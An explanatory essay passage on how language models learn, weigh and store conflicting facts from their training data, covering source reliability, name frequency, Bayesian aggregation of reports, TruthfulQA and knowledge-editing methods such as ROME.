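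Their arithmetic experiment tests the role of the training data more directly. They trained small models from scratch on equations, each beginning with the name of the "agent" that had supposedly written it. Every operator had a true meaning and a false one, such as addition and subtraction, so an equation applying it to 3 and 2 could give either 5 or 1. In one version, some agents used the true meanings at least 80% of the time and others at most 20% of the time. The model then predicted the true result when a mostly truthful agent used an operator it had never seen that agent use. In another version, each agent was truthful about different operators, and the model no longer generalized in this way. It predicted false results even for the most truthful of the agents it was tested on, apparently because the most similar agent had been wrong about that operator.

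If the hypothesis is correct and the fan page is full of spelling mistakes, the model should group the page with untruthful sources and give little weight to its claim about Görlitz, even though the claim is true. It should give more weight to a false claim in the concert program if it groups the program with truthful sources. The comparison of good and poor spelling by Li and colleagues gives this some support, since the correctly spelled version won 59.5% of the time. However, neither version in that experiment was true, and spelling made almost no difference for university subjects (48.1%).

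A model can give a claim little weight and still store it. Joshi and colleagues used linear probes on the arithmetic model's activations and could recover both the true and the false result much better than an unrelated result, whichever agent the equation named. The model seems to compute both and then output the one that suits the agent. A language model might likewise store Görlitz and output it only when a prompt resembles a careless fan page. The rewritten test sentences in Li and colleagues' study are slight evidence against this, because a sentence written like a novel didn't make the novel's version more likely on average. But one short sentence may not be enough to suggest a persona.

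Joshi and colleagues found evidence that models can group truthful sources by some shared feature, but they caution that this feature could be superficial. They gave their arithmetic model each agent's name, whereas a real model has to infer from the text who wrote it.

### How often a name appears

The two versions of Olivia Hamilton's life appeared equally often, but on the web one version of a story can appear hundreds of times more often than another. A preference of about 60% for formal style would probably have little effect if there were four hundred copies of the less formal version.

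In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues measured how a model's accuracy on factual questions depends on how often the relevant facts appear in its training data. For a question such as where Dante was born, they counted the training documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. As this count rose from 10 to 10,000, the accuracy of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, rose from 25% to more than 55%. People who could consult the relevant text did best on the questions with few such documents, so those questions weren't simply harder. The researchers also deleted the relevant documents for a sample of questions and retrained a smaller model. Its accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents.

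A document that mentions both Dante and Florence doesn't necessarily say that he was born there. When Kandpal and colleagues checked 300 such documents by hand, only a third contained enough information to answer the question. *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Kang and Choi, 2023) showed how these co-occurrences can lead a model to a wrong answer. In the training data of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, the name Tim Mitchell appeared with Detroit, his birthplace, in 19 documents and with London in 246, and the model gave London as his birthplace. In 38% of its errors, GPT-J gave a word that co-occurred with the subject more often than the right answer did.

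A model can therefore give a false answer that none of its sources stated. If Marwitz taught in Graz for forty years, most pages about her would mention Graz, and a model might learn to give it as her birthplace even if every page was accurate. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu found that models fine-tuned on a few texts about new facts similarly tended to learn which words occur together instead of the facts themselves.

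Still, the answer most strongly associated with a subject is often correct. Kang and Choi limited the candidates to suitable answers, such as cities for a question about a birthplace, and got about 60% right by choosing the candidate that co-occurred most often with the subject. GPT-J did no better. Frequency alone can also be informative. According to *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026), larger countries tend to appear more often in the training text of the model OLMo-2 (the correlation is 0.62 on logarithmic scales). A model could therefore do fairly well at judging which of two countries is larger by choosing the one mentioned more often in its training text.

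Recent models are far more accurate about obscure entities than earlier models were, but they are still more accurate about popular ones. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) had models write at length about rivers, disasters and cars. GPT-5 scored between 0.74 and 0.88 for factual accuracy on the most popular entities and between 0.50 and 0.63 on the least popular. Llama's scores for rivers fell from 0.58 on the most popular to 0.25 on the least popular.

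Much of this gap may now come from failures of recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models and found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts in its benchmark. They often failed to recall these facts, especially the rare ones, but reasoning before answering recovered many of them. This weakens the older explanation that models get rare facts wrong because they never learned them. The finding may not extend to a birthplace that appears on only one fan page, since such a fact may be much rarer than anything in the benchmark.

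What models write about obscure subjects is also harder to check. For *LLMpedia* (2026), researchers had GPT-5-mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory and checked a sample. For subjects that Wikipedia covers, 68.4% of the content was true, 1.2% was false and they could not verify the rest. For subjects without a Wikipedia article but with usable evidence elsewhere on the web, 57.6% was true, 0.6% was false and 41.8% was unverifiable. A low rate of proven errors about someone like Marwitz may only mean that there are too few sources to show where the model is wrong.

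How often a fact appears in pretraining doesn't fully determine whether a model learns it. *LMEnt* (2025) traced individual facts through pretraining and found that models forgot some that appeared more than a thousand times and learned some that appeared ten times or fewer. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy rises with how often an entity appears and, less strongly, with how often the particular form of its name appears. A model might therefore answer correctly about "Helene Marwitz" but not about "H. Marwitz", although both names refer to the same person.

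Models' beliefs about rare entities are also harder to correct later. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), models given continued pretraining on updated documents learned new facts about frequent entities for a while and then lost them. They learned little or nothing about the rare ones.

### Where the two answers compete

When a model outputs one version of a fact, its weights may still store the other. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on twenty facts in sequence. In 54 cases, the model could no longer answer any test question about an earlier fact, but a plain statement of that fact typically kept 69% of the log-probability gain from its original training.

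Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, tried to locate the conflict between two biographies of the same person inside a model. They invented 2,000 people and gave 1,000 of them a second biography that contradicted the first about either their university or their employer. One of these people, Niels Cavalli, studied economics at the University of Ukopnwm in one biography and finance at the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. His birth date, birthplace and employer stayed the same. The university names are random strings, so the model could not have read about them before, and each begins with a different token. If the researchers give the model Cavalli's details followed by "University of", they can tell from the next token which version it is using.

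They trained four models, each with one to four billion parameters, on all the biographies. For comparison, they trained a "clean" copy of each model on only the first biography of each person. They then used a method called the logit lens, which converts the internal state at each layer into probabilities for the next token, as if the model had to answer at that point. This let them follow the model's uncertainty from layer to layer.

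In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the two copies became more certain at the same rate until about layer 40. After that, certainty kept rising in the clean copy but fell in the copy with conflicting biographies. The other three models showed a similar pattern. Pham and colleagues conclude that a model selects an answer early and that the conflict affects only its last few layers. The earlier layers may instead only narrow the answer down to universities, which would look the same in both copies.

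This finding concerns where the answers compete, which may not be where the model stores them. Zucchet and colleagues located facts mainly in the feed-forward layers, whereas Pham and colleagues intervened only on attention and warn that the logit lens is less reliable in early layers.

To test whether the late layers decide the answer, they took people for whom the model gave the second version and tried to make it give the first. In one method, they replaced the output of a whole attention layer with that of the clean copy. In another, they found the 30 attention heads (the smaller units that make up an attention layer) that contributed most to the first answer and multiplied their effect by five. The table shows how often each method changed the answer.

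| Model | Layer replaced, invented people | Layer replaced, DynamicQA | Heads amplified, invented people | Heads amplified, DynamicQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.4% | 14.1% | 96.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 61.9% | 42.5% | 91.5% | 57.3% |
| OPT (2.7B) | 66.5% | 30.3% | 99.4% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 58.6% | 27.4% | 83.9% | 48.3% |

Amplifying a few heads was usually enough to change which university the model gave for Cavalli. The model learned nothing new about him, so both versions must already have been available. Pham and colleagues also looked for a general mechanism for resolving conflicts by identifying heads that were important for at least half the people, but intervening on these heads worked much less well. They think it more likely that separate groups of heads retrieve each version, and that the model outputs whichever gets the stronger signal from the prompt.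 They acknowledge that a more sophisticated search might still find a shared mechanism.

DynamicQA, the source of the other results in the table, contains facts about real subjects, including some that change over time and some that people dispute. Both methods in the table changed the answer less often for these subjects than for the invented people, and fewer heads supported only one of the two answers. These subjects had also appeared in the pretraining data, where nobody controlled how often each answer occurred. But the conflicts were still partly artificial, because the researchers replaced the facts in some of the texts with false alternatives from the dataset and then trained the models on both versions. A disagreement that built up over hundreds of web pages might be even harder to trace to a few heads.

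Training on a contradiction can also leave a model with neither version. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on false versions of facts, such as Paris being the capital of Germany. For facts the model had not known before this training, it gave the false version 55.6% of the time, neither version 37.2% of the time, and the correct version 7.1% of the time.

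If a model has stored both Graz and Görlitz as Marwitz's birthplace, and the wording of a question determines which one it outputs, it is hard to say that it believes either. A forced choice between two sentences can't reveal this. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) uses a more suitable test, in which models answer from memory and must give every value they recall if reputable sources disagree. A model that said sources disagree on whether she was born in Graz or Görlitz would describe the sources correctly, even if it couldn't tell which of them was accurate.

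## Random errors and consistent errors: when a model can recover the truth from bad text

A reader who can't tell which pages about Helene Marwitz are accurate may still work out where she was born by comparing them. How strongly agreement among the pages supports an answer depends on where their errors come from.

### What agreement is worth to an ideal reasoner

Suppose Marwitz could have been born in any of ten towns, all equally likely at first. Each source names the right town 60% of the time, and when it is wrong, it is equally likely to name any of the other nine. It therefore names any particular wrong town with probability 0.4/9, or about 0.044.

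One source gives Görlitz as Marwitz's birthplace. Bayes' rule multiplies each town's initial probability by the probability that the source would name Görlitz if Marwitz had been born in that town, then divides by the sum of these products. For Görlitz, the product is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. For each of the other nine towns, it is 0.1 × 0.044, and these nine products add up to 0.04. The probability that Marwitz was born in Görlitz is then 0.06/(0.06 + 0.04) = 0.60, the same as the source's reliability.

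If k sources name Görlitz and each found its information separately, the probabilities of their reports multiply:

P(Görlitz | k matching reports) = 0.6ᵏ / (0.6ᵏ + 9 × (0.4/9)ᵏ).

Two matching reports raise the probability of Görlitz to about 0.95, and three raise it to about 0.996. It rises this quickly because each report multiplies the odds of Görlitz over any one rival by 13.5 (0.6 divided by 0.044). If two sources name Görlitz and a third names Graz, the probability of Görlitz is still 0.89. Even if each source were right only 20% of the time, five matching reports would give about 0.86, although five such sources would seldom agree.

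This assumes that the sources are independent. If the second and third writers copied the first, they would have written Görlitz wherever Marwitz was born. Their reports then have a probability of 1 under every hypothesis, so the probability of Görlitz stays at 0.60. A reasoner who can't tell whether a writer copied will arrive at a probability between the two cases. If there is an even chance that the second writer copied the first, two matching reports give Görlitz a probability of 0.70 instead of 0.95.

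Writers can also share an error without copying each other. Suppose each writer looks for Marwitz's birthplace, finds it 60% of the time, and otherwise guesses Graz because she taught there. After three reports of Graz, a reasoner who assumed scattered errors would be 99.6% sure of Graz, while one who knew about the guessing would be only 63% sure. The second reasoner would be certain of Görlitz after a single report of it, since nobody would write Görlitz by mistake.

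### What a next-token model does with the same reports

Next-token training doesn't reward this kind of reasoning, because the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If six of ten independent pages give Görlitz as her birthplace and the other four each give a different town, the best forecast for an eleventh page is roughly 0.6 for Görlitz and 0.1 for each of the other four towns. An ideal reasoner would be practically certain from the same pages that she was born in Görlitz.

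But if the model outputs its most probable answer, that answer will also be Görlitz. The model can recover the truth from scattered errors without favoring truth, because no single error is as common as the correct answer.

Copying removes this advantage. If six independent pages give Görlitz, while one page and its four hundred copies give Graz, a model that matches frequencies will assign Graz a probability of 98.5%. A reasoner who recognized the copies would still be practically certain of Görlitz.

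### Right and wrong solutions to the same problems

A model might still do better than match the frequencies in its training data. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tests whether models favor correct answers when correct and incorrect ones are equally common. The paper is a preprint by a single author, most of its data is mathematics, and its latest version withdraws several claims from the first, including those offered as evidence for the mechanism in its title.

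Each of the main training sets contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, with solutions written out step by step. Every problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one condition, the errors were random. For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15, but the wrong solution might end in 2x + 11. In the other condition, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. If the rule was to expand a(b + c) as ab + c, the wrong answer to the same problem would be 2x + 5. The models started with random weights, so they learned all their mathematics from this contradictory text.

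Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that the program could have generated for each problem and calculated

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ)),

where each P is the probability that the model gives to a complete solution after reading the problem. Since correct and wrong solutions were equally common, a model that only matched frequencies would score exactly 50%.

Researchers more often compare the correct answer with just one wrong answer, which overstates the model's preference for the truth. Suppose that half the solutions to a problem are correct and the rest are divided equally among four errors. A model that matches these frequencies gives the truth a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.125. The truth is then four times as probable as any one error, but only as probable as all the errors combined. In Krestnikov's main data, each problem appeared with only one error,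 but a model that hasn't memorized which one will spread its probability over many, so the comparison has the same bias. Li and colleagues' comparisons of conflicting biographies don't have this problem, because both versions of each life were equally arbitrary.

The table compares the two measures. The last column includes only problems whose correct and false solutions were equally long, because models tend to give shorter texts a higher probability.

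| Parameters | Share of correct solution, random errors | Pairs in which it beat one random error | Share of correct solution, one false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 49.3% |

The model with 86 million parameters assigned 59.0% of the probability to correct solutions, nine points more than if it had matched their frequency in the data. This preference is real but much smaller than the pairwise figure of 87.4% suggests. In a second dataset, where each problem came with either a correct or a wrong solution, correct solutions received 59.4% of the probability, and the preference already appeared at 12 million parameters.

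Small models spread some probability over answers that never appeared in their training text, so their low shares don't mean that they favored errors. In a separate check using training text with no errors, a model with 3.5 million parameters assigned only 64.1% of the probability to correct answers, compared with 99.7% for a model with 86 million parameters.

The correct solutions had no advantage over one false rule at any size. Krestnikov found the same contrast in models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, tested on new problems. Their shares were 54.5% to 56.8% with random errors and 49.3% to 50.7% with a false rule.

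The two kinds of error had different effects when they outnumbered the truth. With four random errors for each correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model still gave the correct solution 36.1% of the probability, compared with the 20% it would have given by matching the frequencies. When the errors all followed a single false rule, the smallest model mostly favored the more common, false solution, doing so in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions were false and in 90% when 80% were.

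Krestnikov also had the models write their own solutions. At 86 million parameters, 52.8% were correct after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with a false rule. He warns that some of this gap may arise only because random errors spread probability across different wrong answers, which leaves the correct answer as the most likely one. That makes the gap poor evidence of a preference for truth. But even if the gap arises this way, the model trained with random errors still gives more reliable answers to someone who asks it a question.

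### Predictable errors

Krestnikov originally explained the preference for correct solutions by compression. Correct solutions all follow from a few compact rules, whereas a model has to memorize random errors one at a time. A model with limited capacity might favor the correct solutions because they take less space to store. If so, correct solutions should do better as the false system becomes more complicated.

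Krestnikov tested this in two ways, and neither test supported it. In the first, the program chose at random among several false rules. Going from one rule to two raised the smallest model's pairwise score from 47% to 79%, and the first version of the paper treated this as its central evidence. But the share stayed at about 48%, so the entire increase came from splitting the errors between two rules. In the second test, a single false rule added a number from a fixed table to the result of a multiplication. Lengthening the table from one entry to 64 made the rule more complicated, but at 86 million parameters the share fell slightly, from 55.6% to 51.3%. He also withdrew his earlier claims that consistent errors do better than the truth and that the preference for truth appears in models of every size.

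The one-entry table is an exception to the main result. Its false rule is perfectly consistent, yet the correct solutions got more than half the probability at every size. This may be because the rule changed only the first multiplication and left the other steps correct, but Krestnikov has not tested an explanation. Consistency alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model will resist an error.

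A further experiment suggests that what matters is whether the model can predict the error. Each problem had about 17 possible wrong answers, and Krestnikov varied how the program chose the one that appeared in the training text:

| How the program chose the wrong answer | Share of correct answer, 474 million parameters |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| By a formula using every number in the problem, which the model never learned | 54.8% |
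| By the sum of two digits | 49.2% |
| By the sum of three digits | 48.8% |
| By one digit, which the model could learn | 43.4% |

With the one-digit rule, the share was also below 45% in every other model from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. This doesn't prove that the models came to favor the false answers. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer still had 65.1% of the probability when compared with only the wrong answer that the digit selected. The lower share may just mean that the model was less sure of the correct answer. The problems also differed between the random and one-digit conditions, so the models may not have learned the mathematics equally well.

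A fan site would make consistent errors if its owner always gave a composer's place of death as the birthplace. The wrong towns would look random to anyone who saw only the list of birthplaces, but a model that had learned where the composers died could predict them. An ideal reasoner who noticed the pattern would stop trusting the site about births and use it as a source on deaths instead. A next-token model would get better at predicting the site's text, but its answers about births wouldn't necessarily become more accurate.

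These results are also hard to apply to Marwitz because biography differs from mathematics. A model that has learned to factor can solve problems it has never seen, so every correct solution supports the others. Birthplaces don't support one another in this way, so a model has to memorize true and false ones alike. The model would favor the true birthplace only if more sources reported it or the model had learned that its source was reliable.

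### Swapping names in Wikipedia

Krestnikov's experiment with Wikipedia is closer to the case of Marwitz. He took 20,000 paragraphs from the English edition and used software to find the named entities, such as people, places and organizations. In one condition, he replaced every entity with a random one of the same type, so that France might become Japan in one paragraph and Brazil in the next. In the other, he gave each entity the same replacement throughout, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". He trained models with 3.5 to 86 million parameters on an equal mixture of original and altered paragraphs, then tested them on 2,000 new paragraphs, each paired with an altered version.

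These results rest on the pairwise measure, on which the models favored the original in 69.5 to 71.5% of pairs with random swaps and 45.9 to 48.7% of pairs with consistent ones. They support the conclusion that models cannot recover the truth from text with consistent swaps, but not that they can recover it from text with random ones. A typical paragraph contained eight entities, so random swaps could produce an enormous number of false versions. A model that only matched frequencies would therefore favor the original over any one of them nearly every time, so a score of about 70% is no evidence that the model favored the truth. With a consistent mapping, each paragraph has just one false version, so matching frequencies gives 50%. The altered paragraphs were also about 28 characters longer on average, and Krestnikov could not correct for this because only 1% of the pairs had equal lengths.

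He tried to calculate the original's share of the probability for paragraphs with only one entity, but even these had about 2,800 possible random replacements. A model trained only on unaltered paragraphs gave the original just 5.6%, so the measure couldn't detect a preference. For consistent swaps, the average share was 52.4%, close to chance, but each test used only 25 paragraphs of matching length.

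The result for consistent swaps is less surprising if we consider what the names in the altered paragraphs refer to. Nearly all the information about "Japan" in these paragraphs comes from writing about France. On Evans's account, France would be the dominant source of that information, so "Japan" might be another name for France there, much as "Madagascar" became a name for the island. An altered paragraph is then a true paragraph with unusual names. If the mapping gives each entity its own new name, a model trained only on these paragraphs can hardly tell which set of names is the ordinary one. On Kripke's account the swapped names are harder to interpret, because the program that inserted them did not intend to refer to anything.

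A false story about Marwitz is easier to detect in principle, because it leaves other names and facts unchanged. If she was born in Graz, for example, the records of a school in Görlitz are harder to explain. One of Krestnikov's experiments with mathematics is weak evidence that such connections help. When he added checks from other kinds of problem to the text containing a consistent false rule, the 86-million-parameter model's pairwise score rose from 51.4% to 60.5%, and the smallest model's rose from 47.2% to 70.9%. But he didn't measure the share, so we can't tell how much of the gain was real.

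### Falsehoods that many people repeat

On the real web, many people repeat the same falsehood because they believe it. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions about such beliefs, in areas including health, law and conspiracy theories. The questions are meant to elicit "imitative falsehoods", false answers that a model gives because they are likely in its training text. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" also counted.

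The best model Lin and colleagues tested, a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions. A person with internet access was truthful on 94%. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones of the same family. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a small version of GPT-3 replied that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light. The largest version had learned its training text better, including the superstition about mirrors, and predicted seven years of bad luck.

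The questions might have been hard for another reason, especially since the researchers had removed many that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. To check, they changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia or common sense, and larger models did better than smaller ones on these versions. Rephrasing the original questions barely changed the scores. Both results suggest that the models had learned most of the false answers from people, rather than being confused by the wording.

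Later models are much more truthful on this test. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance on a version with two answer choices, though they had not measured how people do on that version. The most capable models now often score highest, and scores seem to improve with size even before developers train models to be helpful and truthful. Models without this training still score well below chat models of similar ability. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *JT-Safe-V2*, report scores of 73.4% for Qwen3-32B, 79.7% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 81.9% for Qwen3-235B. Qwen3-235B scored about 87% in another of their experiments, so the figures depend on the setup.

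Some of these scores may also reflect surface features of the answers. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the old multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. Evans and colleagues responded by creating the two-answer version. Nearly all models did better on it than on the old one, which suggests that they hadn't relied on the extra options for clues. But the new version has a similar weakness. In *Judging by the Cover* (2026), a classifier picked out the true answers 68.9% of the time using only six surface features, such as an answer's length and whether it opened with a negation. About 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Removing the pairs that contributed most to this pattern left 476 of 790 pairs and reduced the classifier's accuracy to 52.2%, while the ranking of models stayed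 much the same. The shortcut makes absolute scores hard to interpret, but it probably doesn't explain why some models do better than others.

Models have improved on TruthfulQA, which shows that they can learn to reject widely repeated falsehoods. But the benchmark's questions concern well-known misconceptions, which many reliable pages correct and developers can target in later training. If four hundred websites say that Marwitz was born in Graz, there may be no page that corrects them.

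## Editing one stored fact: the Eiffel Tower moved to Rome

Further training on web text is unlikely to correct a model's false belief about Helene Marwitz's birthplace if no page contradicts it. Developers could instead try knowledge editing, which aims to change one fact in the trained weights and leave the rest alone. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early and influential method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). One of the paper's edits changed the Eiffel Tower's location in the model from Paris to Rome.

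### Finding where a model looks up a fact

Meng and colleagues wrote each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Eiffel Tower, is located in, Paris). A prompt gives the subject and the relation, and the model has to supply the object. The edit replaces Paris with Rome.

To find out where a model retrieves the object, they used causal tracing, which compares three runs of the same sentence. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and predicts Paris, while the researchers record its internal state at every token and layer. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Eiffel Tower". The model can then hardly tell what the sentence is about, and Paris becomes less likely. In the restoration run, they keep the noise but put back one of the recorded states. If Paris becomes likely again, that state carried information that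 the model needed. The size of this effect is

P(Paris, with noise and one state restored) − P(Paris, with noise).

Meng and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 facts with GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. At this token, the feed-forward layers contributed up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The researchers concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network look up a subject's properties once the model has processed its whole name, and that attention later copies the relevant property to the position where the model produces the answer.

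### Changing the value stored under a name

ROME treats the weight matrix W of one feed-forward layer as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k is a list of numbers that represents the subject, and the value Wk is the layer's output. Changing the tower's stored location to Rome requires the tower's key, k*, and a new value, v*, that leads the model to answer "Rome".

The researchers obtain k* by putting various random words before "Eiffel Tower" and averaging the keys that the model produces. They then search for a v* that makes Rome very probable, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a". The penalty is there to keep the tower a tower. The new matrix is

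Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

The difference v* − Wk* is the gap between the target value and the one the layer currently gives. C describes which keys are common in Wikipedia text, and using its inverse reduces the edit's effect on those keys. The denominator scales the change so that the tower's key produces exactly v*. The added matrix is called "rank one" because it is a single column multiplied by a single row.

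The edited model called the Eiffel Tower "the symbol of Rome" and placed it across from St. Peter's Basilica, although the edit had included neither detail. When the researchers changed attention weights instead, the model answered the original prompt with "Rome" but still described the tower as a symbol of France.

They also tested ROME on thousands of other false facts. In GPT-2 XL, the false answer became more probable than the true one in practically every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was still more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning on the false fact also changed the answer, but it left the true answer more probable for similar subjects in only 40.4% of cases.

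Meng and colleagues intended ROME for studying how models store facts, not for maintaining them. It changes one fact at a time, and only in one direction. Putting the Eiffel Tower in Rome doesn't change which landmark the model names when asked about Paris. Changing that answer would need a separate edit.

### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that tracing where GPT-J stores a fact barely helps predict how well an edit to a given layer will work. They tested ROME on 652 facts that the model knew. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results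 raised this only to 94.8%.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that editing one layer can override information from others. If so, a successfully edited model might still contain the information that used to make it answer "Paris", much as the models of Pham and colleagues kept both universities for the same person.

Tracing may still show where information passes through the model as it answers, which is a separate question from where to intervene. It also helped identify the last token of the subject's name as a good place to edit. But its results for a single fact are unstable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording.

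It is no safer to infer where a fact is stored from a successful edit. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, searched for the best possible edit at each location they tested and found that edits at random locations could change a model's behavior as effectively as training the whole model. However, *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that, in models that process speech, edits worked better at layers and word positions with stronger tracing effects. Tracing may therefore be useful for some kinds of model, but ROME's success is not good evidence that Meng and colleagues found where GPT-2 XL stored the tower's location.

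### What else has to change

A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests whether edited models make such related changes and leave unrelated facts alone. The table illustrates five of its six tests using the tower. The scores are for the ROME editing method on GPT-2 XL and, except in the test on other names, are averaged over the benchmark's three parts.

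| Test | Question about the tower | Answer after the edit | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Which country is it in? | Italy | 26.5% |
| Composition with facts about the new object | Who is mayor of the city where it stands? | The mayor of Rome | 37.9% |
| Composition with facts about another subject | Where is Gustave Eiffel's most famous tower? | Rome | 37.7% |
| Other names for the subject | Where is the Tour Eiffel? | Rome | At least 86.8% for every model and method |
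| Unrelated facts about the subject | When did it open? | 1889, as before | 37.6% |

The remaining test, preservation, is for relations that can have several objects. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, for example, Tyka Nelson should still be his sister.

Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits and only questions whose underlying facts the model had known beforehand, so the failures weren't due to missing knowledge. Average scores for ROME and two other editing methods ranged from 38% to 66%, depending on the model and the part of the benchmark. On GPT-J, ROME passed 53.8% of the logical generalization tests for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones, probably because more facts depend on what the model has learned about popular subjects. Hardly anything else in a model's weights depends on Marwitz's birthplace, so by this measure it should be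 easier to edit than the Eiffel Tower's location.

A much simpler method did better. The researchers left the weights unchanged and began the prompt with "Imagine that …" and the new fact. With LLaMA, this beat ROME by 29 percentage points on average. The model could evidently work out many of the consequences when the new fact was in its prompt, but changing the weights did not have the same effect. However, supposing that the tower is in Rome is not the same as believing it, and the supposition lasts only while the sentence is in the prompt.

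Later methods have reduced the problem without solving it. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) attributes some of ROME's failures to "hopping too late". To name the mayor of the tower's city, a model must first retrieve Rome and then its mayor, but it may retrieve Rome only after the layers that could have supplied the mayor. Writing the edit into several layers raised accuracy on two-step questions by 15.5 percentage points, a relative gain of 96%, which implies a rise from about 16% to about 32%. *ChainEdit* (2025), which uses logical rules to extend an edit to related facts, still describes logical generalization as the hardest of Cohen and colleagues' tests. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) found that edits usually succeeded but that models did much worse on questions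 requiring several steps, with a larger gap in smaller models. But it tested mostly old models, including GPT-2 XL and Llama 2.

### The problem of rational revision

These tests assume that we know what the edited model ought to believe, but Hase, Hofweber and colleagues argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) that this is often unclear. Editing a model so that its beliefs stay consistent is a case of belief revision, which philosophers have studied for decades without agreeing on a solution. On the classical theory, someone who learns a fact that contradicts their beliefs should give up the beliefs that explain least and carry the least information, but there is no accepted way to identify them.

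The sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" is compatible with three different histories. Engineers may have dismantled the tower and rebuilt it in Rome last year, in which case it still opened in Paris in 1889. Eiffel may have built it in Rome, in which case the model's beliefs about the Paris world's fair are wrong too. Or the Roman tower may be a copy that has taken over the name, much as "Madagascar" came to refer to a different place. Even the table's expected answer about when the tower opened depends on which history we assume. More extreme edits make it harder to decide what else should change. Hase and colleagues ask what a model should conclude about the Apollo missions if an edit made it believe that the moon was made of cheese.

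The right revision also depends on what the model believed beforehand. Two reasoners with different background beliefs can rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence, so we can't fault a model's conclusion without checking its other beliefs. Working out consequences also takes time and computing power, which even a rational agent should sometimes use for something else.

Hase and colleagues also question whether models have the kind of beliefs that editing assumes. A model might simulate many different authors, so it would be unclear whose belief about the tower an edit changes. This could explain why some edits work in one context and fail in another. Or a model might be more like a database, which nobody expects to correct its own inconsistencies. Even if a model has beliefs of its own, it may never have learned to revise them, because its training text was fixed and predicting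 that text did not require updating old beliefs in response to news. Hase and colleagues mention the experiments of Krasheninnikov and colleagues as a possible exception, since those models learned more from a source that had been useful.

### An edit without evidence

People who hear that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome would want to know who said so, because a report from the French government should change their beliefs a great deal and a joke shouldn't change them at all. A typical editing method receives only the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the answer "Rome". Hase and colleagues point out that this input omits the source of the claim, the evidence for it and the conversation in which someone made it.

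An edit gives the model a very high probability that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, without any evidence that would justify it. Suppose a model instead starts with a probability of one in a million, then reads a news report that the tower is in Rome. If the site would be 1,000 times more likely to publish this if it were true than if it were false, Bayes' rule raises the probability to about one in a thousand. To reach 95%, the report would have to be about 19 million times more likely if true. An edit provides no such ratio, so we can't say how much, if at all, the model should also doubt its maps of Paris.

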